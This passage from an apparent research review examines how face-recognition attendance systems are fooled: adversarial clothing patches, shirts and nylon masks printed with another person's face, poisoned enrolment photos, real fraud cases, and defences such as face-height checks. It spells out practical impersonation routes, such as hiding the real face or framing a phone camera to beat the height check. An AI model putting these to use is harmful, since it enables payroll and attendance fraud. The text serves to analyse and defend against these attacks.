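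On whole-body pictures, an ordinary random patch only slightly lowered mean average precision. This measure is high when a search places the other pictures of the same person at the top of its results.

| Patch on the whole-body picture | Network used to train the patch generator | Network not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Computed | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Computed to look natural | 5% | 43% |

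These figures are relevant to shirts because a re-identification network uses clothes as one of its best clues, since the face may be tiny or turned away. The large drop for the computed patch therefore does not mean that the same patch on a shirt would affect face recognition. In the last row, a patch that might pass as a normal print transferred much less well to the second network, which suggests that disguising a patch can weaken it. When the patch was made three times smaller, precision recovered to as much as 60%.

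The results on faces were weaker. Impersonation succeeded in 27% of attempts on FaceNet, where success meant exceeding a threshold for similarity to the target. On average, the patch raised similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but lowered similarity to the wearer's own record only from 0.75 to 0.69. Some of these attempts would therefore pass a one-to-one check, but a gallery search would still tend to return the wearer.

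An attendance system could supplement face recognition with person re-identification, for instance to follow a pupil around a room after one clear view of her face. A patterned shirt might make the system fail to link later views of her to the first, or link them to someone else. The record of who moved where would then be wrong, but the system could correct it the next time it recognised her face.

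### Garments on sale in 2026

Several companies sell clothing with patterns meant to confuse surveillance software. Much of the 2026 coverage goes back to a July report by Amelia Hill in the *Guardian*. *Privacy-Minded Fashion Aims To Baffle Facial Recognition* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes the report. Hill cautiously describes the patterns as "said to exploit weaknesses in some computer vision systems", a phrase that covers far more than face recognition.

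The Italian label Cap_able says its fabric disrupts "object recognition software", but Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) presents the same textiles as a way to confuse facial recognition. Tuccille quotes the company's description, yet also writes that facial recognition supposedly identifies the wearer of one knitted top as a dog or giraffe. An object detector could produce that result, because its categories may include animals, but a face recogniser can only match a face to people in its gallery.

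Cap_able tests its products on YOLO, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Digital Trends reports the company's claim that versions of YOLO mistook its designs for animals or small figures. If so, the knitwear may hide a person from some object detectors, but its effect on a system that first looks for a face remains unclear. When similar claims circulated in 2023, the face-recognition company NtechLab replied that its technology still worked, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with how face crops work.

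Urban Privacy sells shirts with scattered fake faces from €35, compared with €560 or more for Cap_able's knitted tops. It has also designed the Urban Ghost, a coat with infrared lights around the hood. The lights are meant to overwhelm the sensors of night-vision cameras rather than fool the recognition network. The coat might interfere with an access terminal that relies on near-infrared images, but it probably wouldn't affect an ordinary phone camera in daylight. The company's co-founder concedes that no garment can guarantee immunity.

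The newest product is noRecognition, a crowdfunded line of shirts by Bill Swearingen, an American security specialist. ICTjournal's *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), another article with a headline about fooling facial recognition, reports that he had raised the equivalent of more than 92,000 Swiss francs by 1 September 2026. Swearingen says he ran 31.7 million tests to find patterns that confuse several models at once. Fast Company Middle East reports that the tests were digital and that the shirts should confuse 11 computer vision models.

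The first public demonstration, at the Def Con security conference in August, used a car. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. Swearingen declared the test a success, but it provides little evidence about how a pattern would perform on moving fabric, and it did not involve face matching. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that he provides little technical detail. He also withholds his most effective patterns so that camera makers cannot develop countermeasures, which makes independent checks harder.

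Jennifer Bell, a researcher whom the *Guardian* interviewed, said that nobody had independently tested these products in real-world conditions. The security expert Bruce Schneier repeats her point in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). He fears that the clothing is "mostly security theater" and adds that a software update could undo whatever protection it offers.

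The Mozilla Foundation's review is a partial exception, though it describes an informal trial with one security camera and gives no separate result for Cap_able. The shirts prevented the camera from reporting a human. The review also included one product that works on the face, Reflectacles, which are glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. When the reviewer wore them, the same camera still reported a human, but her iPhone no longer recognised her face. Ma and colleagues' paper patches failed against Face ID, probably because they left its infrared measurements largely intact, whereas the glasses interfered with the infrared light.

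## Can a face printed on fabric pass as a real one, and can the system notice?

A computed pattern on the chest normally stays outside the face crop, but the face detector can pick up an ordinary photograph of a face printed there, because a good print has the eyes, nose and mouth it looks for. If Ana wears a shirt with Ben's face on it, the software may crop the printed face instead of hers and pass it to the recogniser.

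This attack needs no adversarial optimisation, because the print is just another picture of Ben. Ana needs a photograph of him, but no gradients, substitute network or knowledge of the model. A more accurate recogniser does not help defend against it, and may even be better at recognising Ben in a creased print.

In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues measured how well a face printed on a T-shirt passes as a real one. They chose shirts because they are cheap and easy to hide under a cardigan, and because border agencies had already named them as a possible means of attack.

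### A database of 100 shirts

The researchers built their T-shirt Face Presentation Attack database from synthetic faces. They generated 150 portraits with StyleGAN and kept 100 that varied in sex, skin tone and age. They printed each one on a white shirt, large enough to cover most of the fabric. At least two of eight participants wore each shirt, holding eight poses each time, which produced 1,608 pictures. A camera on a tripod photographed them from head to waist in a bright room, against a plain white wall.

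The database originally held only attacks. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) added 152 genuine presentations from 19 people in the same eight poses.

The 2022 study ran three face detectors on the attack pictures: RetinaFace and the older MTCNN and dlib. The table shows how often the detectors found each face, after the researchers discarded boxes of implausible size.

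| Pose | Real face, dlib | Real face, MTCNN | Real face, RetinaFace | Printed face, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | 0.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 99.2% |
| Face mask | 92.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Stretching the shirt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking left | 88.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking right | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
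| Looking down | 88.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up | 89.6% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The detectors found the printed face in nearly every picture. They usually missed the real face only when the wearer covered it with both hands. RetinaFace found every masked and every tilted face, although Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* lists a face mask and a tilted head as equally good ways to hide the real face.

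### How often the printed face matched

The researchers then cut out the printed faces and tested them on ArcFace and an unnamed commercial recogniser. They measured the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is how often a system accepts an attempt to impersonate someone with a physical object. They set the match thresholds using 282,492 comparisons between photographs of different people from a separate collection.

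| Recogniser | Stored image | IAPAR at an FMR of 0.1% | IAPAR at an FMR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | The image on the shirt | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ArcFace | Another image of the same face | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Commercial | The image on the shirt | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Commercial | Another image of the same face | 96.7% | 99.1% |

The 2026 paper summarises these results as an IAPAR of about 99%. That figure is for an attacker who has a copy of the stored image, for instance from a stolen passport. Ana is more likely to have some other photograph of Ben, so the rows with another image are a better guide to attendance systems.

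Even those rates may overstate how often the shirts would succeed in a real workplace. The other images were copies of the printed portrait that software had edited to change the age, pose, smile or lighting. Two photographs of a real person, taken years apart with different cameras, may differ more. The thresholds were also lax, and stricter ones would stop more shirts. The researchers call them high-security, but they allowed an FMR of 0.1%. In a gallery of 1,000 people, keeping a stranger's chance of a match near 1% requires an FMR of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

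### When the camera sees two faces

These match rates measure only the last step of the attack, because the researchers selected the printed face themselves. At a real terminal, Ana's own face is normally in the picture too, and the result depends on which face the software selects.

The detector's confidence is a poor guide to which face is real. When the wearers stood normally, RetinaFace gave both faces an average score of 0.98, and MTCNN gave both 1.00. Dlib scored the real face slightly higher, at 0.60 to 0.56. When the wearers put on a face mask, dlib's score for the real face fell to 0.17, while its score for the printed face stayed at 0.56. A terminal that used dlib and kept the most confident detection would then probably log Ben, the printed face, although dlib could still detect Ana, the wearer.

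Software that keeps only the largest face in the picture may well choose a print that fills the front of a shirt. If the software instead keeps the face nearest the centre, the outcome depends on the heights of the camera and the wearer.

The classroom system designed by Trivedi and colleagues compares every face it finds with the gallery, so Ana could wear a shirt printed with Ben's face and have them both marked present without hiding her own. However, the print would have to be recognisable from several metres away, and the shirt study includes no test at that distance.

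A terminal meant for one person at a time can reject any picture with two faces, and Ibsen and colleagues expect that some systems would then take another picture or call a member of staff. To avoid this, the wearer would have to cover their face. RetinaFace still detected the wearer's covered face in 24 of 201 pictures, which leaves about 88% with only the printed face. If ArcFace accepts 92.7% of those, the attack succeeds in roughly 82% of pictures. Anyone watching would probably notice someone covering their face to check in, so this version of the attack suits an unattended terminal.

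The researchers also suggest hiding the real face with an adversarial patch. Ma and colleagues' cheek patches made RetinaFace miss most faces, so a wearer might combine them with a printed shirt and keep her hands free. There appears to be no published test of that combination.

### Detectors that examine only the face

Most presentation attack detection (PAD) methods examine the face crop for traces of a fake, such as the interference patterns that appear when a camera films a screen. In 2022, Ibsen and colleagues tested several of these methods on 1,604 of the shirt pictures and 728 frontal pictures of genuine faces. None of the methods had been trained on shirt attacks.

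The table gives each method's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of attacks it accepts equals the share of genuine faces it rejects. The last column shows the share of genuine faces each method rejects at a stricter setting that lets through only 5% of the shirts.

| Method | Equal error rate | Genuine faces rejected at the stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on other attacks | 25.8% | 72.3% |
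| Colour-and-depth network trained on other attacks | 26.1% | 62.8% |
| The same network, using colour only | 24.2% | 63.3% |
| Anomaly detector trained only on genuine faces | 21.7% | 42.7% |
| Variation in depth across 468 points on the face | 16.3% | 33.5% |
| Depth variation and anomaly detector combined | 12.5% | 18.5% |

The two networks were trained on masks, prints, screens, wigs and make-up, and this training did not carry over well to shirts. The simple depth measurement did better than either network. A printed face has some depth when the fabric curves over a body, but that depth varies differently from a real head's.

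An equal error rate of 12.5% is still too high for daily use. At the stricter setting, the combined method would reject about 19 of 100 honest employees on the first attempt and still accept one shirt in 20. Its real performance may be worse, because the researchers scaled the two scores using the same test data they used to measure the errors.

### Checking how high the face is

All these methods discard the most obvious clue, that the face is on somebody's chest. The 2022 study left this clue out to keep the comparison with existing methods fair. The check that Ibsen and colleagues published in April 2026 uses the whole image.

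RetinaFace finds the faces, and YOLOv7, a later member of the YOLO family, finds the people. Each detection is a box, and the algorithm notes the height of its top edge, counted downwards from the top of the picture. It then takes the lowest face and the highest person, and calculates

d = max over faces of y(face) − min over people of y(person),

where y is the position of the top edge. The algorithm normalises this difference and reports an attack if the result exceeds a threshold. If it finds no face or no person, it returns no score.

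As an invented example, suppose the picture is 720 pixels high and the box around Ana starts at pixel 60. Her own face starts at pixel 90, a difference of 30, and a face printed on her shirt starts at pixel 380, a difference of 320. If the algorithm divides these differences by the picture's height, the scores are 0.04 and 0.44. The check always uses the lowest face, so it gives 0.44 whether or not Ana covers her real face.

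On the database, any threshold from about 0.3 to 0.4 perfectly separated the scores of the shirt pictures from those of the genuine pictures. The idea is sound for this attack, but the test was small and easy. The researchers set the threshold using the same pictures on which they report the result. The genuine pictures also show only 19 people, so zero errors is statistically compatible with false alarms for up to about 15% of people. The result is not directly comparable with the 12.5% either, because the earlier methods were tested on a different set of genuine pictures.

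The algorithm also assumes that only one person is in view. The researchers consider this realistic for automated border gates, where a traveller stands alone in a closed space. At an office entrance, however, a tall colleague may stand behind a short one, and the software may then compare the shorter person's face with the top of the taller person's head and raise a false alarm.

In a classroom, the check would fail constantly. Pupils in the front row appear lower in the picture than those at the back, so the lowest face and the highest person almost always belong to different pupils. A developer could instead match each face to its body and measure how high the face sits within that body's box. But the boxes overlap when pupils sit in rows, and the real face of a pupil in front may appear at the chest of the pupil behind. The researchers suggest treating any second face or person as a warning,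 which suits a terminal for one person but not a classroom.

The check also depends on the person detector finding the wearer's head. Some clothing can hide its wearer from such detectors, and Ana could in principle wear a computed pattern around the printed face. If the detector misses her, the algorithm returns no score, so the attendance software has to treat a missing score as a failed check. A pattern that only shifts the top of the detector's box down to her shoulders would be more dangerous, because the printed face would appear at a normal height.

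Changing the camera's framing may be an easier way around the check. The test camera always showed the wearer from head to waist, but an employee who checks in by phone could point the camera so that her head is out of the picture. The person detector might then draw a box that starts at the top edge of the picture, with the printed face just below it. The score would be low, and she would not have to hide her real face. This attack is inferred from the algorithm and has not been tested, but a phone app that relied on the check would also need to verify that the head is in view.

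The wearer could also pull the shirt up in front of her face, so that the print is where a face should be. Ibsen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running a conventional detector on the face crop as well.

Honest users could cause errors that the database does not capture. A raised arm may lift the top of the person's box far above the face, and none of the eight poses includes a raised arm. An employee wearing a T-shirt with a large portrait would set off the alarm every time. The single camera, bright light and white wall also made people easier to find than they would be in a crowded corridor.

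### Nylon masks printed with another person's face

A printed face can also be worn as a mask. In September 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026) reported that nylon masks printed with someone else's face can mislead advanced biometric systems, and that they are cheaper and easier to obtain than silicone masks. The report draws on material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). NTNU professor Raghavendra Ramachandra warns that lifelike masks can fool systems from mobile phones to access control in *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), a Forskning.no article produced by the university.

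For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (November 2025), Manasa, Patwardhan, Ramachandra and colleagues ordered 28 masks from a seller on Etsy, an online marketplace. Each is a stretchy nylon hood, printed with a photograph of a face, that follows the shape of the head underneath. Twenty-five people wore the masks, both over the face and on the back of the head, and the researchers also put them on three mannequins. They took 51,218 attack images from short iPhone videos, along with 3,760 images of 100 people without masks.

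They then tested five existing PAD methods, none of which had seen a nylon mask in training. Each result is an average over four versions of the method, each trained on a different combination of public datasets.

| Method | Equal error rate, mask over a person's face | Equal error rate, mask on the back of a person's head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% |
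| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% |

The best methods therefore detected most of the masks. The researchers think the stretched fabric leaves regular traces, such as blur and missing fine detail, that a detector can find. CF (short for "causal features") had the lowest error rate for masks over the face. Despite its name, it is a trained PAD network, not the attribution-based causal analysis that hides influential pixels.

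GACD's four versions performed very differently. For masks over the face, the standard deviation was 20.8 percentage points, more than the average, so the choice of training data could decide whether the method was useful. The ranking also changed when a mannequin wore the mask on the front. CF's equal error rate rose to 6.7%, and DGUA did best with 4.2%.

Manasa and colleagues tested whether software detects the masks but do not report how often a recogniser matched a masked wearer to the person in the photograph, so their paper does not establish that the masks succeed at impersonation. The shirt results make it plausible, since both attacks present a photograph to the recogniser. But nylon stretches over the wearer's nose and cheekbones, which may distort the printed features. Even realistic masks do not always match. In an earlier study that Ibsen and colleagues cite, two commercial systems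 accepted custom silicone masks in at most 28.2% of attempts at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and rejected them when that rate was set to 0.01%.

If the nylon masks do match, comparing the height of the face with that of the body would not expose them, because the printed face is where the wearer's own face should be and is the only one the camera captures. The system would have to detect the fabric or require an action the print cannot perform, such as blinking.

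## What would an attacker gain in an attendance system, and what has happened?

At most attendance terminals, an attacker gains more from impersonation than from dodging. If Ana passes as Ben, the system marks him present while he stays at home, but if it fails to recognise her, she only loses credit for a day she worked.

A false attendance record can be worth money or a qualification, because employers calculate wages from attendance logs and some colleges use them to decide who may sit an exam. In the Indian state of Telangana, student teachers' exam eligibility depends on face-recognition attendance from the 2026–27 academic year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Recognition Tied To Exam Eligibility*.

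Ben is usually a willing partner in this kind of fraud, whereas studies of impersonation tend to treat the target as a victim. He can give Ana his staff number for a one-to-one check. If he submitted his own enrolment photo, he can also give her that file to print. The T-shirt tests suggest that the enrolment photo is more likely to match than another picture of him.

Dodging helps an attacker mainly where cameras log people as they pass. Suppose Ana leaves at three, and the system assumes that staff stay until five unless it sees them go. A pattern that hides her at the door would get her two hours' unearned pay. It would not hide a late arrival, because a system that records the first sighting would log her even later. To hide one, she would need a colleague to check her in at nine, and could then wear the pattern when she arrives at ten to avoid a second, contradictory record.

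Panigrahi reports in *Nuh* that officials in the Nuh district of Haryana, India, found discrepancies in teachers' clock-out times and want to record departures automatically. She gives no cause for the discrepancies. Automatic recording would stop teachers from skipping the check, but it could also give them a reason to dodge the camera.

A cruder way to avoid a record is to break the machine. Service engineers found water inside several biometric attendance machines in Delhi government offices, with no apparent source nearby, and officials suspect sabotage, according to The Tribune's *Water found inside biometric machines, Delhi Govt suspects tampering*. Breaking the machine has an advantage over dodging because it stops everyone's attendance from being recorded, so no one person stands out as absent.

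### Kiosks, gates, phones and classrooms

The best way to cheat depends on who is watching and who controls the camera. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Setting | Who might notice a disguise | Likely route to a false record | Does dodging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended kiosk | Nobody at the time, though a security camera may film it | A printed mask or another disguise, with repeated attempts | Rarely, because the system marks the wearer absent |
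| Supervised gate | A guard or supervisor | A manipulated enrolment record, which needs no disguise later | Rarely, because the guard can ask for another attempt |
| Phone selfie | Nobody | The employee's own face, from the wrong place | No, because the employee wants the check-in to succeed |
| Classroom camera | The teacher and other pupils | A printed face among the real ones, or a teacher who helps | Rarely, unless a pupil wants to hide when she left |

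An absent employee who checks in by phone may not need to fool the recogniser. She can use her own live face from home, which no defence against adversarial patterns would stop, so the app has to verify where she is. This matters as employers replace fixed machines with phones. Karnataka, another Indian state, has told its education offices to do so, according to Prajavani's *ಶಾಲಾ ಮಕ್ಕಳಿಗೆ ಇ–ಹಾಜರಾತಿ ಕಡ್ಡಾಯ*, a report in Kannada. The Tribune reports that Delhi's Social Welfare Department is considering a phone-based face check with real-time location for field staff.

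In a classroom, the teacher may have the best opportunity to cheat. Jagran Josh's *West Bengal Schools to Test AI-Based Facial Recognition System for Student Attendance* describes an app that records attendance from a photograph the teacher takes of the room. A teacher would notice a pupil in a strange mask, but she also chooses what to photograph. Unless the app checks for live faces, she might be able to include printed portraits of absent pupils.

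West Bengal's school education minister, Dipak Barman, says some teachers mark absent pupils present out of sympathy, so that the pupils can still take their board exams. He gives this as a reason for the state's new biometric attendance system in Hindustan Times' *Bengal govt schools to introduce biometric attendance from January 2027*. A school can also gain from inflated numbers. Karnataka requires teachers to take face-recognition attendance three times a day and ties free midday meals to the results, partly to prevent fake entries, according to Deccan Herald's *Midday meal strictly linked to students’ attendance in Karnataka*. The state treats false numbers as a financial irregularity.

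### Printed masks in Wenzhou

The Star's *China public servants use face masks to bypass facial recognition* (December 2025) reported the best-known recent case. A resident alleged that staff of a neighbourhood committee, the lowest tier of city administration, in Wenzhou in eastern China had worn paper masks printed with their colleagues' faces so that one person could check in for several. A surveillance camera above the check-in machine filmed them.

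The resident had complained to higher authorities in October, and the government reportedly promised to respond by 31 December. The number of staff who took part is unknown. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also describes ordinary printed faces.

The Star cites an earlier report of this method, from 2022, in which the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily found that custom-printed faces fooled some face-recognition machines. Online shops sold the printed faces for 10 to 40 yuan, or about US$1.40 to US$5.60. At that price, an employee has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern, at least while the terminal accepts a flat picture. Better liveness checks could change this, because they might stop paper masks but not patterned glasses.

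No publicly reported case of attendance fraud appears to have used an adversarial pattern. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful impersonation leaves an ordinary entry in the log. In Wenzhou, the evidence of fraud came from a second camera, not the attendance system.

### Changing the stored face

An attacker needs to manipulate a gallery entry only once, whereas a disguise has to work at every check-in. This can be simple for people who run the system, as in a Hong Kong court case described by ICAC (2025), the city's anti-corruption commission. Workers at a construction site scanned their faces to enter and to record attendance. With the help of the administrator who operated the system, an assistant general foreman had the stored pictures of six workers replaced with a foreman's picture. The foreman then scanned his own face to create their attendance records.

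The records showed between 36 and 43 days of work for each of the six, who had been told they did not need to come. The contractor paid more than HK$250,000 in wages, or roughly HK$1,000 for each false day, and the money eventually reached the two foremen. All eight defendants had pleaded guilty by 1 September 2025. The investigation began with a corruption complaint.

A routine search for duplicates in the gallery should have found the foreman's face under several names. A guard at the gate would have seen nothing odd in this scheme, because the foreman wore no disguise, and a better recogniser would still have correctly matched his face to the stored pictures.

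*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack for an insider who can enrol himself but cannot edit the database. He wears an adversarial patch only while the system takes his enrolment picture, or uploads a picture of himself wearing it. The patch moves his stored embedding towards those of his accomplices. Afterwards, he and his accomplices can all pass under his identity with bare faces.

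To design the patch, the computer first averages the accomplices' embeddings. If a_1 to a_N are their photographs, the average is

c = (1/N) · Σ_n f(a_n).

It then searches for the pattern that achieves

max over p of S(f(A(x, p)), c),

where x is the insider's photograph. This is the impersonation objective from before, with a group average in place of one person's embedding. The insider still matches the record because most of his face remains uncovered.

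In an early test that showed the effect, Wu and colleagues digitally placed a 25-by-25-pixel patch on the insider's cheek and used an 18-layer ArcFace network with a threshold of 0.24.

| Face at check-in | Similarity to the ordinary record | Similarity to the patched record |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, first photograph | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Insider, second photograph | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| First accomplice | 0.20 | 0.43 |
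| Second accomplice | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Both accomplices crossed the threshold. At the threshold of 0.40 from Ana's example, the second would have failed.

The attack is much harder when it must work for several accomplices at once. With randomly chosen accomplices, it worked for 9 of 10 individuals, 10 of 45 pairs and 4 of 120 groups of three, but for no larger group. The researchers therefore selected people who resembled both the insider and one another. The next table shows their white-box results for 100 insiders from a public set of face photographs. An attack counted as successful only if every accomplice passed.

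| Network | 1 accomplice | 2 accomplices | 3 accomplices | 5 accomplices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99% | 97% | 88% | 61% |
| Mobile-FaceNet | 100% | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 85% | 57% | 5% |
| MagFace, 18 layers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 69% |
| MagFace, 50 layers | 100% | 85% | 50% | 6% |

These are simulations with image files. Wu and colleagues also ran laboratory tests that included two commercial systems, ArcSoft and Face++. Across their experiments, the highest success rate with two accomplices and no access to the target system's inner workings was 79%. That rate depends on having a pool of possible accomplices to choose from, which a worker who wants one particular friend to cover for him doesn't have.

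The attack also suits attendance fraud less well than break-ins. Suppose Ben enrols with a patch so that Ana can pass as him. If Ana is enrolled too, a gallery search will still return her own record, because it is the closer match. The attack therefore needs either a one-to-one check against Ben's record or a stand-in who is not enrolled. A duplicate search could catch the fraud if Ana is enrolled, because Ben's new record has to resemble her face, but it would not catch a stand-in who has no record.

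*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2025) names attendance machines as a setting for its attack, where administrators ask employees to send in face pictures online. A neural network adds faint changes to an outsider's photograph so that the recogniser also rates it as similar to an employee. The employee then submits the altered photograph as a picture of himself.

The example uses the face service of Aliyun, a Chinese cloud provider. At first, the outsider's similarity to each of the employee's three stored pictures was under 15%, far below the default search threshold of 67.87%. The altered picture scored 72%, 73% and 69% against those three pictures, which met the service's recommended threshold of 69% for adding a picture to an existing person's record. A different photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the altered picture, so the system would accept him as the employee. That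 score was only about two percentage points above the search threshold, and poor lighting at check-in might bring it below.

Huang and colleagues also tested services from Tencent and Face++, and report higher success rates than earlier methods. They expect the altered picture to pass an administrator's inspection because the changes are hard to see. But the picture starts as a photograph of the outsider, so it should still look like him to a person. An administrator who knows the employee, or compares the new picture with the old ones, would have good reason to reject it. In a large organisation that handles uploads in bulk, administrators may not look that closely.

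Liveness checks at the terminal do not help against either attack, because the person who checks in is real. The organisation can instead take enrolment pictures itself, with a member of staff present and nothing on the employee's face. Wu and colleagues assume that guards are absent or inattentive when the insider enrols on the spot, so supervised enrolment removes a condition their attack needs. It would not have stopped the Hong Kong fraud, because the supervisors took part. Preventing that kind of fraud requires separate approval for changes to the gallery, or a change log that the operator cannot edit.

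### Millions of pupils

In November 2026, Hindustan Times reported that West Bengal plans to introduce biometric attendance on 2 January 2027 in about 69,000 schools, which have 16 million pupils and 400,000 teachers. The minister said that 150 schools would join a pilot first, while Jagran Josh reported 100. EdexLive's *West Bengal plans to introduce biometric attendance in schools from January* puts the pilot in December, which leaves at most a month to learn from it. One state official conceded that poor infrastructure may make the deadline hard to meet.

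Karnataka took longer to introduce face-recognition attendance in its schools. The Hans India's *AI in classrooms* described a plan in June 2025 to cover 52,686 schools and more than 5.2 million pupils that academic year. A coalition of 31 experts and organisations objected that leaked face data could endanger children, according to The Independent's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition to track student attendance*. The state missed its first date and issued a new order. It launched the system on 1 June 2026 after a trial in one district, according to Sundararajan's (2026) *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges*.

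The programme's approved cost was about 21.6 million rupees. If it still covers 52,686 schools, that is about 410 rupees per school, far too little for infrared or depth cameras. Any defence would therefore have to work with pictures from an ordinary phone.

Nuh has installed 835 face-recognition devices for a planned 250,000 users. Officials told Panigrahi that teacher attendance rose from around 50% to 66% in six months. Pakistan's Sindh province approved a face-recognition attendance system for schools in six districts, starting on 17 August 2026, according to The News' *CM approves facial recognition attendance system for schools from Aug 17* (2026).

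At this scale, deliberate errors could be hard to spot among ordinary ones. If all 16 million pupils in West Bengal came to school and the system missed 1% of them, it would wrongly mark 160,000 absent that day. Teachers would need a way to correct the record by hand, which they could also use to mark an absent pupil present.

Fooling a face check is less useful when attendance is also recorded in another way. One government department in Tamil Nadu, India, requires its staff to use a biometric system, pass a face check and keep a manual register, according to People Matters. A colleague in a mask could pass the face check for an absent employee, but the other two records would still show the absence unless the colleague falsified them too.

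## What is Highly Confident Near Neighbor classification, and how well did it work where it was tested?

Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN) classification tries to undo an attacker's changes to an image before the network classifies it. The "neighbour" is a slightly altered version of the incoming image, not the nearest person in a gallery or a training image. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) studies a different method, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image.

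Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), a different team from the designers of the UniID enrolment attack, proposed two defences in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. The first rejects an image if the network is not confident about it, and the second is Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN). Both need a network that has had adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool it. The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, so the results may not carry over to faces and worn patterns.

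The network in these tests ends with a softmax layer, which turns its scores into one probability per label, with the probabilities summing to 1. F(x)_l is the probability of label l for image x, and the network's confidence on x is the largest of these probabilities.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss on the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

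L(θ, x, y) = −log F(x)_y,

where y is the correct label. The loss is zero if the network gives the correct label a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A network trained this way can do very well on clean images and still fail on almost all of them after tiny, carefully chosen changes.

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the attacker into the training objective:

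min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over Δ of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ] }.

Here Δ is a change the attacker may make to the image. In the CIFAR-10 tests, she may change every colour value by up to a radius δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues used a network that Madry's team had trained with a radius of about 0.03, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

Training alternates between the two parts of this objective. The computer first keeps the network fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most. It takes small steps along the gradient and returns any value that passes the limit to that limit. Then it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. This takes much longer than ordinary training because every step needs a new attack. The attack finds only an approximate maximum, so the network may never be trained on the worst change.

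### Why confident mistakes become rare

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that a good network should make high-confidence predictions for images that look like real cats or dogs, and low-confidence predictions for everything in between. Images that it confidently assigns to different classes should then lie far apart.

They call this property (p, q, δ)-separation. A network has it if at most a fraction q of images have a version within distance δ that the network labels wrongly with confidence of at least p. The definition does not count less confident mistakes.

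Adversarial training encourages this property. Suppose the attacker can alter an image of a cat so that the network gives "dog" a probability of at least p. The probabilities sum to 1, so "cat" gets at most 1 − p, and the worst-case loss for this image is at least −log(1 − p).

Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most ε, it can reach a value a in at most a share ε/a of cases, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above ε. With ε as the average worst-case loss, this gives

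share of images with a confident mistake nearby ≤ ε / (−log(1 − p)).

For example, a network would have a loss of ε = 0.5 if, for every image, it gave the correct label a probability of about 61% in the worst case.

| Confidence in the wrong label | Largest possible share of images |
|---|---|
| At least 0.50 | 0.72 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.22 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.11 |

The guarantee in the first row is weak, since nearly three quarters of the images could have a mistake nearby. Wu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this limit without further assumptions. But very confident mistakes must be much rarer, even if training has gone only moderately well, so a system can treat low confidence as a warning.

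The choice of loss affects how useful the warning is. With the squared loss (1 − F(x)_y)², the limit is ε/p², which never falls below ε however high the confidence.

Nobody knows the true value of ε, because it depends on the worst possible change to every image the network might be given. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the separation property directly. They searched within a radius of 0.03 around each of 300 test images for an image that the network labelled wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.9. They found one for 26 of the test images (8.7%) with the adversarially trained network, and for 277 (92.3%) with an ordinary network.

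From the 26 images, they calculate with 90% probability that at most 18.7% of all images have such a mistake nearby. This treats a failed search as proof that no mistake exists. In their next experiment, a different attack found equally confident mistakes for 29.7% of images at the same radius, so the first estimate was too optimistic.

### Rejecting images below a confidence threshold

The first defence gives no answer if the network's confidence is below a threshold. To test it, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly. For each image and each wrong label, they searched for the altered version with the highest confidence, using 10 random starting points and 100 steps from each. This is an adaptive attack because it maximises the confidence that the threshold checks.

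The table shows the share of images for which the attack produced a wrong answer that the network accepted. The last two columns show the share of unaltered images that passed the check. The lower this share, the more often the check would reject honest users.

| Attack radius | Successful attacks, no threshold | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 | Clean images kept at 0.90 | Clean images kept at 0.99 |
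|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
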